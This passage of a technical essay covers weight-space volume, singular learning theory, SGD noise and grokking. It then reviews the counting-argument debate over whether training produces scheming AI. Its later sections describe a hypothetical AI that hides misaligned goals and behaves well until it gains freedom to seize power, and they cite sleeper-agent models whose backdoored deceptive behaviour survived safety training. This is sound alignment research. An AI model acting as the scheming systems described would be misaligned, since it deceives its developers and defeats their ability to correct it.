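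Bad settings can produce errors that are hard to notice. In a small transformer, Hitchcock and Hoogland found that SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate values when its steps were too large. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) reports runs in which the sampler moved from the solution under study to a different one with lower loss, so the result no longer applied to the original solution.

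Comparisons between similar networks may still be informative. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with different optimizer settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries part of each step into the next) all led to lower estimates of λ and higher test accuracy, although the training loss reached zero in most runs. Optimizer settings can therefore affect which kind of solution training reaches.

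### What the estimates mean for language models

Urdshals and colleagues estimated λ for Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. Networks with a higher λ should need more precise weights, so the team checked the estimates by rounding the weights more and more coarsely until the loss rose by 0.5. Over selected stretches of training, the number of rounding levels needed rose almost linearly with the estimated λ (R² of at least 0.98).

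This is weaker support than the fit suggests. Both quantities generally rose during training, so anything else that rose steadily would also correlate with the number of levels. The theory predicts a straight line for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of levels, rather than for the number of levels itself, though the two are hard to tell apart over a narrow range. The estimates of λ were only in the hundreds, which Urdshals and colleagues consider unrealistic for models with millions or billions of weights. They also found that the results depend on the sampling temperature, which should cancel out in theory.

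*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) examines how far SGLD moves from the trained weights, using 154 checkpoints of Pythia-1B on a bracket-matching task. With standard settings, SGLD changed weights by several times their typical size and altered the model's predictions, so the samples did not describe the immediate surroundings of the trained network. When the pull toward the trained weights was strong enough to keep the predictions unchanged, the prior almost entirely determined the samples.

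Ji and colleagues therefore sampled only within a region where predictions stayed nearly the same. Within it, curvature accounted for almost all of the estimate, and the main correction was typically about 0.03%. The estimate kept growing as they lowered the temperature, because there was no clear division between directions that affect the predictions and those that do not. As a result, the measurements do not converge to a single value of λ.

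The estimates still contained some information about how the model works. Ji and colleagues ranked 144 parts of the final network by estimated λ, and again by how much removing each part changed the predictions. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.64 on artificial bracket strings but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

Scherlis and Belrose also found that their estimated volume for Pythia 31M grew roughly as the threshold to the power N/2, as it would for a quadratic loss. This is the largest exponent that singular learning theory allows. They attribute it to measuring KL divergence instead of loss, or to the Gaussian prior. Their sampling method may also contribute, because almost every random direction includes some steep components, so the distance to the edge grows as the square root of the threshold even if many other directions are flat.

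### Why sharp minima can generalize

Many researchers have argued that flat minima, where large changes to the weights barely raise the loss, generalize better than sharp ones. Flat minima also tend to have large local volumes. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) tested how this depends on the amount of data by training networks on different fractions of a data set and comparing the volumes around them using the same training examples. For most tasks, they measured the volume of the region in which the average training loss stayed below 0.1.

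A network trained on 60 MNIST images reached a test accuracy of about 67.5%, while one trained on all 60,000 reached 97.7%. Both fit the 60 images. When volume was measured using only the loss on those 60 images, the first network had the larger volume, so the flatter solution generalized worse.

A network's flatness depends on which examples the loss includes. Many rough rules can classify 60 images, and some of them tolerate large changes to the weights. Classifying 60,000 images correctly requires more precise weights, and changing those weights can also cause errors on the original 60. When Fan and colleagues added images to the loss, the networks trained on fewer examples soon exceeded the loss threshold, and their volume fell to zero. The volume of the network trained on the larger set also shrank, but it became the largest of those that remained. Something similar happens in the example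 with one perfect network in a million, where the perfect network remains after added examples rule out the others.

In the image tasks, the largest distance to the edge fell as a power of the number of training examples. For the main MNIST network, the exponent was −0.18, so ten times as much data shortened the distance by about a third. Because the network has roughly 235,000 weights, that shortening reduces the volume by about 43,000 orders of magnitude. The exponent changed to −0.26 when Fan and colleagues lowered the loss threshold to 0.01.

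The pattern did not always hold on spiral data or modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around at 97), where the network that training found sometimes had less volume than networks trained on more data. Fan and colleagues suggest that there may be so many of the small regions around such networks that together they have the most volume. The differences in volume were also about as large as the differences between repeated runs.

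Networks trained on modular arithmetic also reached sharp minima that generalize. During grokking, the volume shrank steadily while test accuracy stayed level and then rose sharply. The network probably learns a rule that is simple but requires precise weights, so a solution can be simple without being flat.

When the training set stays the same, flatter minima often generalize better. Fan and colleagues found this when they used smaller batches or a training method designed to find flat regions. Adding wrongly labelled examples usually made the volume much smaller, even when they amounted to only about 3% of the original data. The researchers conclude that most sharp minima generalize poorly but a few generalize very well.

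These comparisons use the simple estimate with 500 directions and no preconditioning. The overall trends stayed the same with 50 directions and with other loss thresholds, although on the spiral data the threshold could change which minimum appeared larger. Neither check would detect an error caused by differences in the regions' shapes.

### Rescaling the weights

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017), Laurent Dinh and colleagues raised a more general objection to explaining generalization by flatness. Scaling one layer of a ReLU network up and the next down by the same factor can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the function. Curvature alone therefore cannot explain why a function generalizes.

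Local volume can be less sensitive to rescaling than curvature is. For a network with two weights that computes w₂w₁x, Fan and colleagues proved that rescaling does not change the area that straight lines can reach from a minimum. The result does not extend to layers of different sizes. Multiplying N₁ parameters by a factor a and dividing N₂ others by a multiplies the uniform volume by a^(N₁−N₂). In their main MNIST network, doubling the values in the first layer and halving those in the second would increase the volume by about 50,600 orders of magnitude.

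Fan and colleagues reduce this problem by measuring changes relative to the size of each layer's weights. The unit of volume then depends on a network's weights, so one cannot add up different networks' volumes as shares of a single weight space. The learning coefficient λ avoids the problem because smooth, reversible changes of coordinates do not affect it, as Lau and colleagues prove. Rescaling changes only the constant in front of c^λ, but the share of weight space also depends on that constant.

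Fixing the prior measure makes functions' shares of weight space comparable, but rescaled copies of the same network still have different local volumes. For example, the weights (10, 0.1) and (1, 1) give the same function w₂w₁x, but the density of a standard Gaussian prior is about 2 × 10²¹ times lower at (10, 0.1). To remove the dependence on scale, the region must be defined by behaviour, and the prior measure added up over all the weight settings that produce it, including every rescaled copy. This total is the function's share of weight space, P(f). A local estimate with a KL threshold covers only the part of the total around one copy.

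## Assumptions of the calculations that real training violates

Most volume calculations assume independent random inputs, a learner that samples solutions in proportion to their probability, a very large network, and one round of training on a fixed data set. Practical training violates all four, though some violations are more harmful than others.

### Structured inputs

The replica calculation for the perceptron assumes that input components are independent, mainly so that the copies' weighted sums are jointly Gaussian. The components of real inputs are correlated. Goldt, Mézard and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks*, cite estimates that MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, vary along only about 14 dimensions, and that CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 components, vary along about 35.

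Their hidden manifold model imitates this structure. Each input begins as D independent Gaussian numbers, its latent coordinates. A fixed matrix turns these into N weighted sums, and a nonlinear function f, such as the sign, acts on each sum. The resulting inputs lie on a curved D-dimensional surface in N-dimensional space. A teacher network computes the label from the latent coordinates, which the student network does not receive.

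Goldt and colleagues showed that the weighted sums in the student and the teacher are still jointly Gaussian when N and D are both large. The function f affects this distribution only through the averages of f(u), u·f(u) and f(u)² over a standard Gaussian number u. For the sign function these averages are 0, 0.80 and 1, so each input component acts like 0.80u plus independent noise with variance 0.36. A calculation that needs only the joint distribution of the weighted sums can therefore treat the inputs as Gaussian.

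The result requires that the student's weights not align closely with any single column of the matrix. Training can break this condition, because a student that learns to detect one latent coordinate has weights closely aligned with one column. *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks* (2020) gives a theorem whose conditions one can check for a particular student, teacher and data generator.

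Clustered data can also break the equivalence. Suppose inputs form two clusters, centred at +3 and −3 along some direction, with unit variance within each. A perceptron whose weights point in that direction has a weighted sum between −1 and 1 on about 2% of inputs. A single Gaussian with the same overall variance puts 25% of inputs there, greatly exaggerating how many are close to the decision boundary. For weights at right angles to that direction, the weighted sum has the same distribution in both cases. In line with this, Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Are Gaussian data all you need?*, found that whether a single Gaussian predicts the errors correctly depends on how the target's weights align with the means and covariances of the clusters.

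A correct prediction of the error doesn't imply that the weighted sums are Gaussian. *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) shows that, with a squared loss, the Gaussian calculation can give the right performance even when a trained model's outputs on new inputs are not Gaussian. *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (2024) points out that an earlier proof for clustered data relies on a condition that nobody can verify from the data distribution alone. These results mostly concern the weights that minimize a training loss, but a volume calculation would need the equivalence to hold for typical solutions, which may have different weights.

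### Gradient descent in a quadratic valley

The Bayesian distribution over weights, proportional to the prior measure times e^(−nL), describes an equilibrium, so it does not depend on training history. Scherlis and Belrose use a quadratic loss to show why gradient descent does not produce this distribution.

Suppose the loss has a curvature of 1 in one direction and 10 in another, and the starting weights have a standard deviation of 1 in both. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, multiplies the distance from the minimum in each direction by e^(−ht) after time t, where h is the curvature in that direction. At t = 1 the standard deviations are 0.37 and 0.000045, a ratio of about 8,100. In the Bayesian distribution with many examples, the ratio is √10, or about 3.2. Longer training increases the mismatch, and at t = 2 the gradient flow ratio is about 66 million.

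Scherlis and Belrose therefore doubt that training samples from the Bayesian distribution within a valley. They consider it more plausible that the probability of ending in a valley is proportional to the prior measure of its basin, the set of starting points from which training leads there. This is true by definition for gradient flow that starts from the prior. But the basin can be much larger or smaller than the low-loss region inside it. If a basin contains 90% of the starting points but only 1% of the low-loss volume, gradient flow ends there 90% of the time, while a learner that samples low-loss weights by volume ends there 1% of the time.

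Adaptive methods such as Adam could also change which networks training finds. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that these methods partly take steps of equal size in function space instead of weight space. This would cancel some of the advantage that simple functions get from filling more of weight space, and might explain why adaptive methods often generalize worse than SGD.

### Where the noise in SGD leads

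Adding noise to gradient flow restores the equilibrium distribution if the noise is equally strong in every direction and training runs for long enough, but the noise from SGD's random batches is stronger in some directions than in others.

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, calculated the distribution that SGD with a constant learning rate settles into near a minimum. They assumed small steps, Gaussian noise that does not depend on the weights, and a quadratic loss. Along a direction with curvature h and gradient noise of variance c, the weights then have variance

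ηc/(2Bh)

where η is the learning rate and B is the batch size. With n examples, the Bayesian variance is 1/(nh). The two agree if η = 2B/(nc), but a single learning rate can satisfy this in every direction only if c is the same in all of them. In practice the noise is stronger in steep directions. If c is proportional to h, SGD spreads equally far in every direction, whereas the Bayesian distribution is ten times narrower along a direction with 100 times the curvature. Gradient flow without noise has the opposite fault, because it makes the steep directions too narrow.

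Mandt and colleagues show how to choose the learning rate, the batch size and a separate scaling for each direction to make the match as close as possible. Their formula describes only the region around one minimum, so it cannot predict which minimum training reaches. They note that the time to escape from a minimum typically grows exponentially with the height of the barrier around it.

Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, dropped the assumption of a quadratic loss. They proved that SGD's long-run distribution balances a tendency towards low values of some function Φ against a tendency to spread over as much of weight space as possible, which is an effect of volume. But Φ equals the training loss only if the noise is equally strong in every direction. In the image classifiers they measured, nearly all the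 noise lay in between 0.3% and 2% of the directions. With noise this uneven, SGD would settle around points that are not minima of the loss, and travel in closed loops instead of jittering at random. A small network they trained for 100,000 passes through the data showed slow periodic movements. The proof assumes that a unique long-run distribution exists and that the part of the motion responsible for the loops neither concentrates nor dilutes probability.

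SGD's long-run distribution differs most from the Bayesian distribution where different weights compute the same function. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and Ueda, 2023) studies networks such as one with two weights, u and w, and the loss (uwx − y)², in which doubling u and halving w leaves the function unchanged. Gradient flow keeps u² − w² at its starting value. Noise of equal strength in every direction makes the weights wander ever further along the curve of equivalent settings. SGD instead drives u² − w² to zero, at a rate proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size (η/B). Its long-run distribution therefore occupies a set with zero volume, and its KL divergence from the Bayesian distribution is infinite.

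An argument from volume can survive the infinite divergence, because all the points on the curve compute the same function. SGD could end at an unusual point on every such curve and still find each function in proportion to its total volume. But in this model the noise also affects the function. If x and y are positively correlated, the product uw never settles at a negative value, and above a critical value of η/B it collapses to zero. The critical value is one third when the true slope, the variance of the inputs and the variance of the label noise are all 1. The product collapses even though the loss and the volumes are the same at every learning rate.

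Using finite steps has a similar effect to adding a term to the loss. *Neural Thermodynamics* (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2025) derives this term as η/4 times the average squared size of the batch gradients and calls it an effective entropy, although it is not the logarithm of a volume. For the two-weight network, both this term and the curvature are 50 times as large at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1). The theory predicts that gradients grow when the learning rate falls, because the penalty on them becomes weaker. This happened in an image classifier when the researchers cut the learning rate after 100 passes through the data.

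### Grokking as the relaxation of a glass

A training run may also stop long before it reaches any long-run distribution. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* applies this idea to grokking, in which a network generalizes only late in training, by comparing it to the behavior of glass. When a liquid cools rapidly, its molecules stop moving freely before they can form a crystal, and the resulting glass relaxes very slowly towards a more stable state. In the analogy, the training loss is the energy, fitting the training data is the rapid cooling, and the late improvement is the slow relaxation.

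The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on arithmetic with remainders, such as finding the remainder of x + y after division by 67. They used half of the 4,489 pairs of numbers for training. They then used Yang and colleagues' method to estimate the entropy at each combination of training loss and test accuracy.

An earlier study by Rubin and colleagues described grokking in two-layer teacher–student networks as a first-order phase transition, like freezing, in which the network must cross a barrier between two states. An entropy barrier would appear as a range of intermediate test accuracies with less volume than the accuracies on either side. The new measurements showed no such range for x + y or x² + y, the two tasks on which the transformer showed grokking. At low training loss, typical networks already generalized well, but the network that training reached first was far from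 typical. On a third task, x³ + xy² + y, neither trained nor typical networks generalized.

For the first two tasks, volume therefore predicts where training ends up but not where it is for most of the run. The paper attributes the delay to the tiny gradients at low training loss, but its measurements don't fully exclude barriers. The volume at a given accuracy is a sum over all regions of weight space with that accuracy, so it can vary smoothly even when those regions are hard to travel between. For example, the ±1 perceptron has an enormous number of solutions that small steps cannot connect. The paper also suggests that its disagreement with Rubin and colleagues may come from the different networks and data.

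Holding the length of the weight vector at 30 removed most of the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing. Trained networks then stayed close to typical ones, though their test accuracy was still slightly lower. An optimizer called WanD was built to test whether generalization requires small weights. It adds noise and pushes the network away from levels of training loss that it has already visited often. Networks trained with WanD generalized after about 2,000 steps, roughly as soon as with AdamW (a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights), but with almost no delay after fitting. They did so even though the length of the weight vector grew to about 175. So far WanD has worked only on arithmetic tasks, and it becomes unstable close to generalization.

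Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, explain the delay before generalization without using volume. They analyze gradient flow with weak weight decay, which shrinks the weights. The network first moves quickly to a surface where the training loss has no slope, then drifts along it towards smaller weights. The drift time is inversely proportional to the weight decay, so halving the weight decay roughly doubles the delay. Networks trained with WanD can generalize without small weights, but this does not contradict the theory, because WanD is not gradient flow with weight decay.

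### Infinite networks at a fixed load

The replica method takes the numbers of weights and examples to infinity at a fixed load. This limit makes transitions sharp and lets theorists ignore any contribution to the entropy that grows more slowly than the number of weights.

Those contributions can matter when there are far more weights than examples. Consider a network with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, which has about a million weights. With one example per weight, a million yes-or-no labels from a teacher drawn from the prior lower the logarithm of the volume by up to 693,000 on average. The number of ways to rearrange the hidden units has a logarithm of about 5,900, which is negligible in comparison. With only 1,000 examples, the labels lower the logarithm by at most 693, so the rearrangements matter more than the data in a comparison of specialized and unspecialized solutions.

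The Gaussian approximation that Mingard and colleagues used for their MNIST classifiers relies on another limit, in which the layers are infinitely wide and the number of examples is fixed. Ariosto (2024), in *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks*, objects that the number of units in a layer and the number of examples are usually comparable in practice. The thesis instead lets both grow in proportion, which yields a formula for the test error of networks that have one hidden layer and predict a number, and an approximation for deeper ones. For the network above, 1,000 examples would be one per hidden unit but only 0.001 per weight, so a result that assumes a fixed number of examples per weight may not apply.

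No choice of limit covers everything that affects training. *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas* describes networks by just a load and a temperature. It warns that real networks have many more settings, such as batch size and learning-rate schedules, and that these can interact in complicated ways.

### Training in stages

Developers usually train a language model on a large body of text (pretraining), then on smaller, more specific data (fine-tuning), and often then use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Fine-tuning starts from one pretrained network instead of a random draw from the prior. Even if each stage selected solutions with probability proportional to their volume, the final network might not be selected that way from the solutions that fit all the data.

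The five-weight perceptron is small enough to work this out exactly. Its first example leaves 16 settings: the teacher, five settings with one minus sign and ten with two. Suppose "pretraining" picks one of the 16 at random, and "fine-tuning" then changes as few weights as possible to fit the other three examples, breaking ties at random. The teacher and the five settings with one minus sign already fit all the examples, so fine-tuning leaves them unchanged. In a setting with two minus signs, it changes one of those signs to plus.

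| Final setting | Share of the solution volume | Probability after two stages |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher | 1/6 ≈ 17% | 1/16 ≈ 6% |
| Each setting with one minus sign | 1/6 ≈ 17% | 3/16 ≈ 19% |

The expected test error rises from 31% to 35%, even though the first stage sampled exactly by volume and the final network fits the same four examples. If pretraining produced a particular setting with two minus signs, fine-tuning never reaches the teacher.

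The relevant volume after pretraining could be defined in several ways. One is the share of the original prior that fits both sets of data, but this predicts the outcome only if fine-tuning lasts long enough that its starting point no longer matters. A second definition fixes most of the pretrained weights and counts settings of the rest, as in Yang and colleagues' polymer experiment, which varied only the last layers of a language model. A third replaces the prior with a Gaussian centred on the pretrained weights, which requires choosing its width. Suppose solutions of kind A lie at distance 1 from the pretrained weights along some direction, and solutions of kind B lie at distance 3 but have a million times the volume. With a standard deviation of 0.5, kind A is about nine times as probable as kind B. With a standard deviation of 1, kind B is about 18,000 times as probable as kind A. Choosing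 the width would require measuring how far fine-tuning moves the weights, and a Gaussian may describe that movement poorly.

The theory of SGD gives some guidance on how much the starting weights affect the trained network. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) concludes that SGD ends at solutions that do not depend on the starting weights, while the solutions found by gradient descent without noise depend on them strongly. But this covers only the directions in which symmetries keep the loss constant, such as rescaling one layer against the next. Removing the influence of each layer's starting scale doesn't help remove the influence of the function the network computed after pretraining. Ziyin and colleagues also found that the starting weights have lasting effects in their solvable model. For instance, if all the weights start at zero, they remain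 there, and in two-layer networks the ratios between the contributions of different hidden units never change.

Reinforcement learning removes the fixed data set as well. The network's current policy, its probabilities of taking each action, determines which examples it sees next. The formula for the Gibbs learner's success rate, V(m+1)/V(m), no longer applies, because it assumes that the next example does not depend on the network drawn. One can still define a volume in a fixed environment, as the amount of weight space where the expected reward exceeds a given level. But training provides little information about an action that the policy rarely tries, even if much of weight space favours that action.

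A policy with one adjustable weight and two actions shows how large this effect can be. Let the weight be the logarithm of the odds of choosing the better action, whose probability is p. Gradient ascent on the expected reward changes the weight at a rate proportional to p(1 − p). The policy reaches p = 0.5 about 75,000 times faster from p = 0.1 than from p = 0.000001. The better action is the more probable one on half of the weight's range in both cases, so the difference in speed comes entirely from the starting policy. For a language model, pretraining and any fine-tuning determine the starting policy. Two behaviours that earn the same reward and fill equal volumes can therefore have very different chances of emerging if the model already shows one occasionally and the other almost never.

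## The argument from counting the goals an AI could learn

Different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training and different behaviour elsewhere. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) describes an agent that learned to play a video game in which a gold coin was always at the edge of the screen. The agent learned to go to the edge instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin around during training would make the two goals lead to different behaviour.

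When several goals lead to good behaviour in every training situation, which one an AI learns depends on the inductive biases of the learning method, meaning its tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes the same point about goals that fit the training rewards. If training finds solutions roughly in proportion to their volume, an AI would be most likely to acquire the kind of goal whose solutions take up the most volume.

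### Why schemers might outnumber other systems

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) uses "scheming" to mean performing well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. For example, a system might want something its developers would not want, and understand that training will change it if it reveals this goal. It could then behave well until it has more freedom to act.

The counting argument assumes that a system pursues goals and understands how it is being trained, and that scheming would help it achieve long-term goals. Suppose the developers reward the system for collecting gold coins in each episode, or round of training. A system that doesn't scheme needs a fairly specific goal to score well. It could want the coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could have almost any goal that extends beyond the episode, because scoring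 well now would help it later. More possible schemers than non-schemers would therefore score well, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument but doubts its last step, which assumes that training is equally likely to select each possible system. Most arrangements of car parts don't form a car, yet people build cars. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may still choose a Mexican one because he prefers the food. Carlsmith also notes that the space of possible goals seems infinite, so comparing parts of it requires a measure, not just a count.

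He also cautions that selection could be strong enough to outweigh a large difference in the number of goals. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming goal, and each step of gradient descent could halve the set of goals, 100 extra steps would be enough to overcome the difference, and a large training run might have a million steps.

This works only if the steps remove schemers faster than non-schemers. If both kinds give the same answers, each new example removes the same share of both, and the ratio of the schemers' volume to the non-schemers' stays at 2¹⁰⁰ however long training lasts. But a small difference in performance is enough to change the outcome. If each example reduces the ratio by 1%, the two volumes are equal after about 6,900 examples. Carlsmith thinks such a difference is plausible, because a schemer has to use some of its reasoning to work out when to behave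 well.

Carlsmith finds the "hazy" version of the counting argument more persuasive. In this version, there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to think training avoids it. He calls it unprincipled and informal. Taking other considerations into account, he puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a system that is somewhat better than human, pursues goals coherently, understands its situation and learned from varied, long, real-world tasks.

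### The same argument predicts overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that a parallel counting argument would predict that trained networks overfit, when in practice they usually generalize. A network that generalizes must compute a fairly specific function, while a network that overfits can do almost anything on inputs outside the training set, so more functions overfit than generalize.

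Their example is a network that learned to add two four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the training set. The trained network generalized to the remaining problems, whereas a function chosen uniformly from those that fit would get only about one in 20,000 of them right. Wider networks also usually generalize better, although counting functions suggests they should generalize worse because they can compute more functions.

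Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule of giving every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any. The result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. If a falling die were equally likely to stop in any orientation, it would often come to rest on a corner. They conclude that counting provides no evidence for scheming, and suggest a probability of perhaps 0.1% that scheming emerges spontaneously in future AI systems.

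The addition example refutes the step from "more functions" to "more likely", which fails because some functions fill vastly more of weight space than others. The hazy argument is harder to refute. In a comment on the post, Carlsmith says that someone who knew nothing about how neural networks behave would have been right to take overfitting seriously. The failure of counting in one case is also little evidence about other cases, just as Bob's decision to play golf in a town with many more cinemas than golf courses is little evidence about where he eats.

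The success of deep learning is also only limited evidence that schemers are rare. An overfit network does badly on test inputs of the same kind as the training data, but a capable schemer would do well on them, so low test error doesn't distinguish a schemer from a system with the intended goal. Belrose and Pope mention poisoned networks, which fit the training data but generalize badly, as evidence that training avoids bad solutions even when they exist nearby. But those networks also fail ordinary tests, which a capable schemer would pass.

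To infer from good generalization that scheming is unlikely, one would need to identify a property that makes networks generalize and that schemers lack. Carlsmith asks what this property is. Simplicity is the obvious candidate, but then one has to show that schemers are less simple than other systems.

### From functions to weight settings

Hubinger replied to Belrose and Pope that he agreed counting functions is invalid, but that his own counting arguments had always been about parameterizations, or weight settings. A function that generalizes may have far more of these than one that overfits.

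Hubinger used computer programs written as strings of random bits to show how a valid count could still favour schemers. A schemer and a system with the intended goal both need a model of the world and a procedure for finding good plans. He assumed these parts take the same number of bits in each, so only the goal differs. Suppose the intended goal takes 40 bits to specify, while a schemer needs 20 bits to specify that it has some long-term goal and another 30 to specify which one.

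Any particular scheming goal then takes 50 bits, and random bits produce it about a thousandth as often as the intended goal. But any values of the last 30 bits specify a scheming goal, so there are 2³⁰ (about a billion) of them, and together they are about a million times as common as the intended goal. The same calculation does not predict overfitting, because a short program that generalizes also leaves many later bits free.

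The result depends on the assumed lengths. If scheming required 25 more bits to encode the machinery for deciding when to behave well, the intended goal would be 32 times as common as all the scheming goals together. A commenter also pointed out that the intended goal may have many harmless alternatives that perform equally well in training. If there were 34 million of these, each 40 bits long, they would outweigh the original set of scheming goals by 32 to 1. Hubinger accepted this point and defended the model as a simple illustration of how to count properly. He also said one could dispute the assumption that the 20 bits common to all schemers are fewer than the bits needed for the intended goal.

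Belrose objected that nothing shows conclusions about random programs carry over to neural networks. Hubinger was willing to count over a network's actual weight settings, but said that researchers don't understand that space well enough to do so effectively. Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, considered this a decisive weakness, arguing that if nobody understands the space well enough to count in it, Hubinger's arguments cannot have rested on such a count. To rescue the argument, someone would have to say what share of weight space leads to scheming.

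The objection leaves the argument unsupported, but it doesn't show that schemers have less volume. The example below compares two classes of networks that do equally well in training. The numbers are invented, and A and B are two ways weight space could be divided.

| Quantity compared | Non-schemers | Schemers | Schemers' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of goals | 10 | 1,000 | 99% |
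| Number of functions | 10⁶ | 10⁹ | 99.9% |
| Prior measure, A | 10⁻⁵⁰ | 10⁻⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Prior measure, B | 10⁻⁵⁰ | 10⁻⁵³ | 0.1% |

In A, the average function has the same volume in both classes. In B, the average scheming function has a millionth of the volume of the average function in the other class. Differences this large are common, as in the network with seven binary inputs. We can't tell whether A or B is closer to the truth by counting goals or functions.

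The dispute continued after 2024. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) write that there are, in some sense, vastly more schemers than "fitness-seekers", systems that aim at whatever gets them selected, such as reward. A commenter replied that counting arguments are invalid unless they are based on the prior of neural networks. A follow-up to that article, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains that the difference in motives matters because systems that behave almost identically in training can lead to radically different outcomes after deployment.

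### Which measure to use

*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a recent forum post, compares the problem to Bertrand's paradox. The paradox concerns a random chord, a straight line between two points on a circle, and the probability that it is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. "A random chord" has no definite meaning until one specifies how to draw it. Similarly, the share of goals that are dangerous depends on how one represents the space of goals.

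Belrose makes a similar objection to claims that the space of possible minds is enormously broad, asking how anyone could define a non-arbitrary measure on that space.

For a neural network, a natural measure is the known distribution from which developers draw the starting weights. Belrose considers this the right measure, but thinks an argument based on it no longer relies on indifference and so isn't a counting argument. Under this measure, each class of networks has a definite share of weight space, as long as we can say which networks belong to it.

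Belrose and Pope doubt that a network has a definite goal that could be classified. They see goals as a way of describing patterns of behaviour, and reject the idea of a separate "goal slot" whose contents determine everything else. Carlsmith replies that people represent goals explicitly, as when someone buys a flight because they want to go to New York, and that a capable AI might do the same.

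A volume argument can avoid part of this disagreement by defining the classes by behaviour. One could ask how much of weight space belongs to networks that behave well in training but seize power when they have a real opportunity. This definition omits the motive in Carlsmith's, so it would also include some systems that behaved well in training for other reasons. Applying it also requires knowing what a network would do in situations that its developers cannot safely create.

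A commenter on the Bertrand post argues that only a vanishing fraction of the weight settings that produce a superintelligent system would make it friendly. The post's writer accepts weight settings as a more reasonable starting point, but replies that perhaps only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs. Evolution produced legs anyway because it did not choose sequences at random. The commenter's claim is also about all superintelligent networks, while the relevant comparison is between networks that have done well in the same training.

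### Does simplicity favour scheming?

Since random networks often favour simple functions, both sides have asked which kind of system is simpler. Hubinger regards scheming as a simple strategy that accounts for a lot of training data, so he sees networks' tendency to learn simple patterns instead of memorizing as a reason to expect scheming. Carlsmith agrees that a schemer's goal can be simpler, because there are so many to choose from. But he thinks the difference is probably small, since any capable system needs detailed concepts of honesty, human values and reward. A schemer could be simpler only in the part that turns one of these concepts into a goal. He guesses that the extra reasoning scheming requires is a disadvantage that outweighs this benefit.

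Belrose and Pope expect inductive biases to work against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it can get away with misbehaving. They also argue that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with the long chains of reasoning that scheming seems to require. These are reasons to expect schemers to occupy a smaller volume of weight space, but they don't provide an estimate of that volume. However, a system that can plan over long periods for its users already has much of the machinery that scheming needs.

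*You Are What You Eat* (2025) uses singular learning theory to argue that training could settle on a simple, misaligned solution even if the data uniquely specify the intended behaviour. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a simpler substitute might have a learning coefficient λ low enough to outweigh its slightly higher loss. The paper calls this argument a proof of concept. The argument would not show that the substitute is a schemer, since a system can pursue a crude goal openly.

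Hubinger also cites experiments on "sleeper agents", language models that researchers trained to behave badly when a particular signal appears. Later safety training did not remove this behaviour from the larger models, and some of them continued to reason deceptively while giving acceptable answers. Hubinger first said that this disproved the idea that training naturally removes deceptive reasoning, then called it strong but not definitive evidence against it. Turner objected that the researchers had trained the behaviour in directly, so the result is weak evidence about deceptive reasoning that arises in pursuit of some other goal. The experiments show that later training can leave an existing behaviour in place, but they don't measure how often training would produce that behaviour or how much of weight space it fills.

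The participants agree more about some kinds of training than their overall conclusions suggest. Hubinger considers scheming unlikely in models that have only learned to predict text, and worries more about what comes after pretraining. Turner's criticism concerns pretraining followed by light training on human feedback. He thinks training a system hard on the outcomes of its actions may well produce lasting goal-directed reasoning, though not necessarily scheming. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* rates this path to scheming "very unlikely to plausible", depending on a model's inductive biases and where people deploy it.

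## What estimating the share of each objective would require

The dispute over scheming would be easier to resolve if someone could say how much of weight space leads to each objective. Let A and B be two objectives, and choose test inputs on which they call for different outputs. The quantity to estimate is

R = μ(fits the training data and follows A on the test inputs) / μ(fits the training data and follows B on the test inputs)

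where μ is the prior measure. If R is 100 and training finds solutions in proportion to their volume, it produces A 100 times as often as B.

### How training data change the ratio

Each new example leaves some fraction of A's volume and some fraction of B's, so the ratio changes by

R(m+1)/R(m) = (share of A's volume that is right on example m+1) / (share of B's volume that is right on example m+1)

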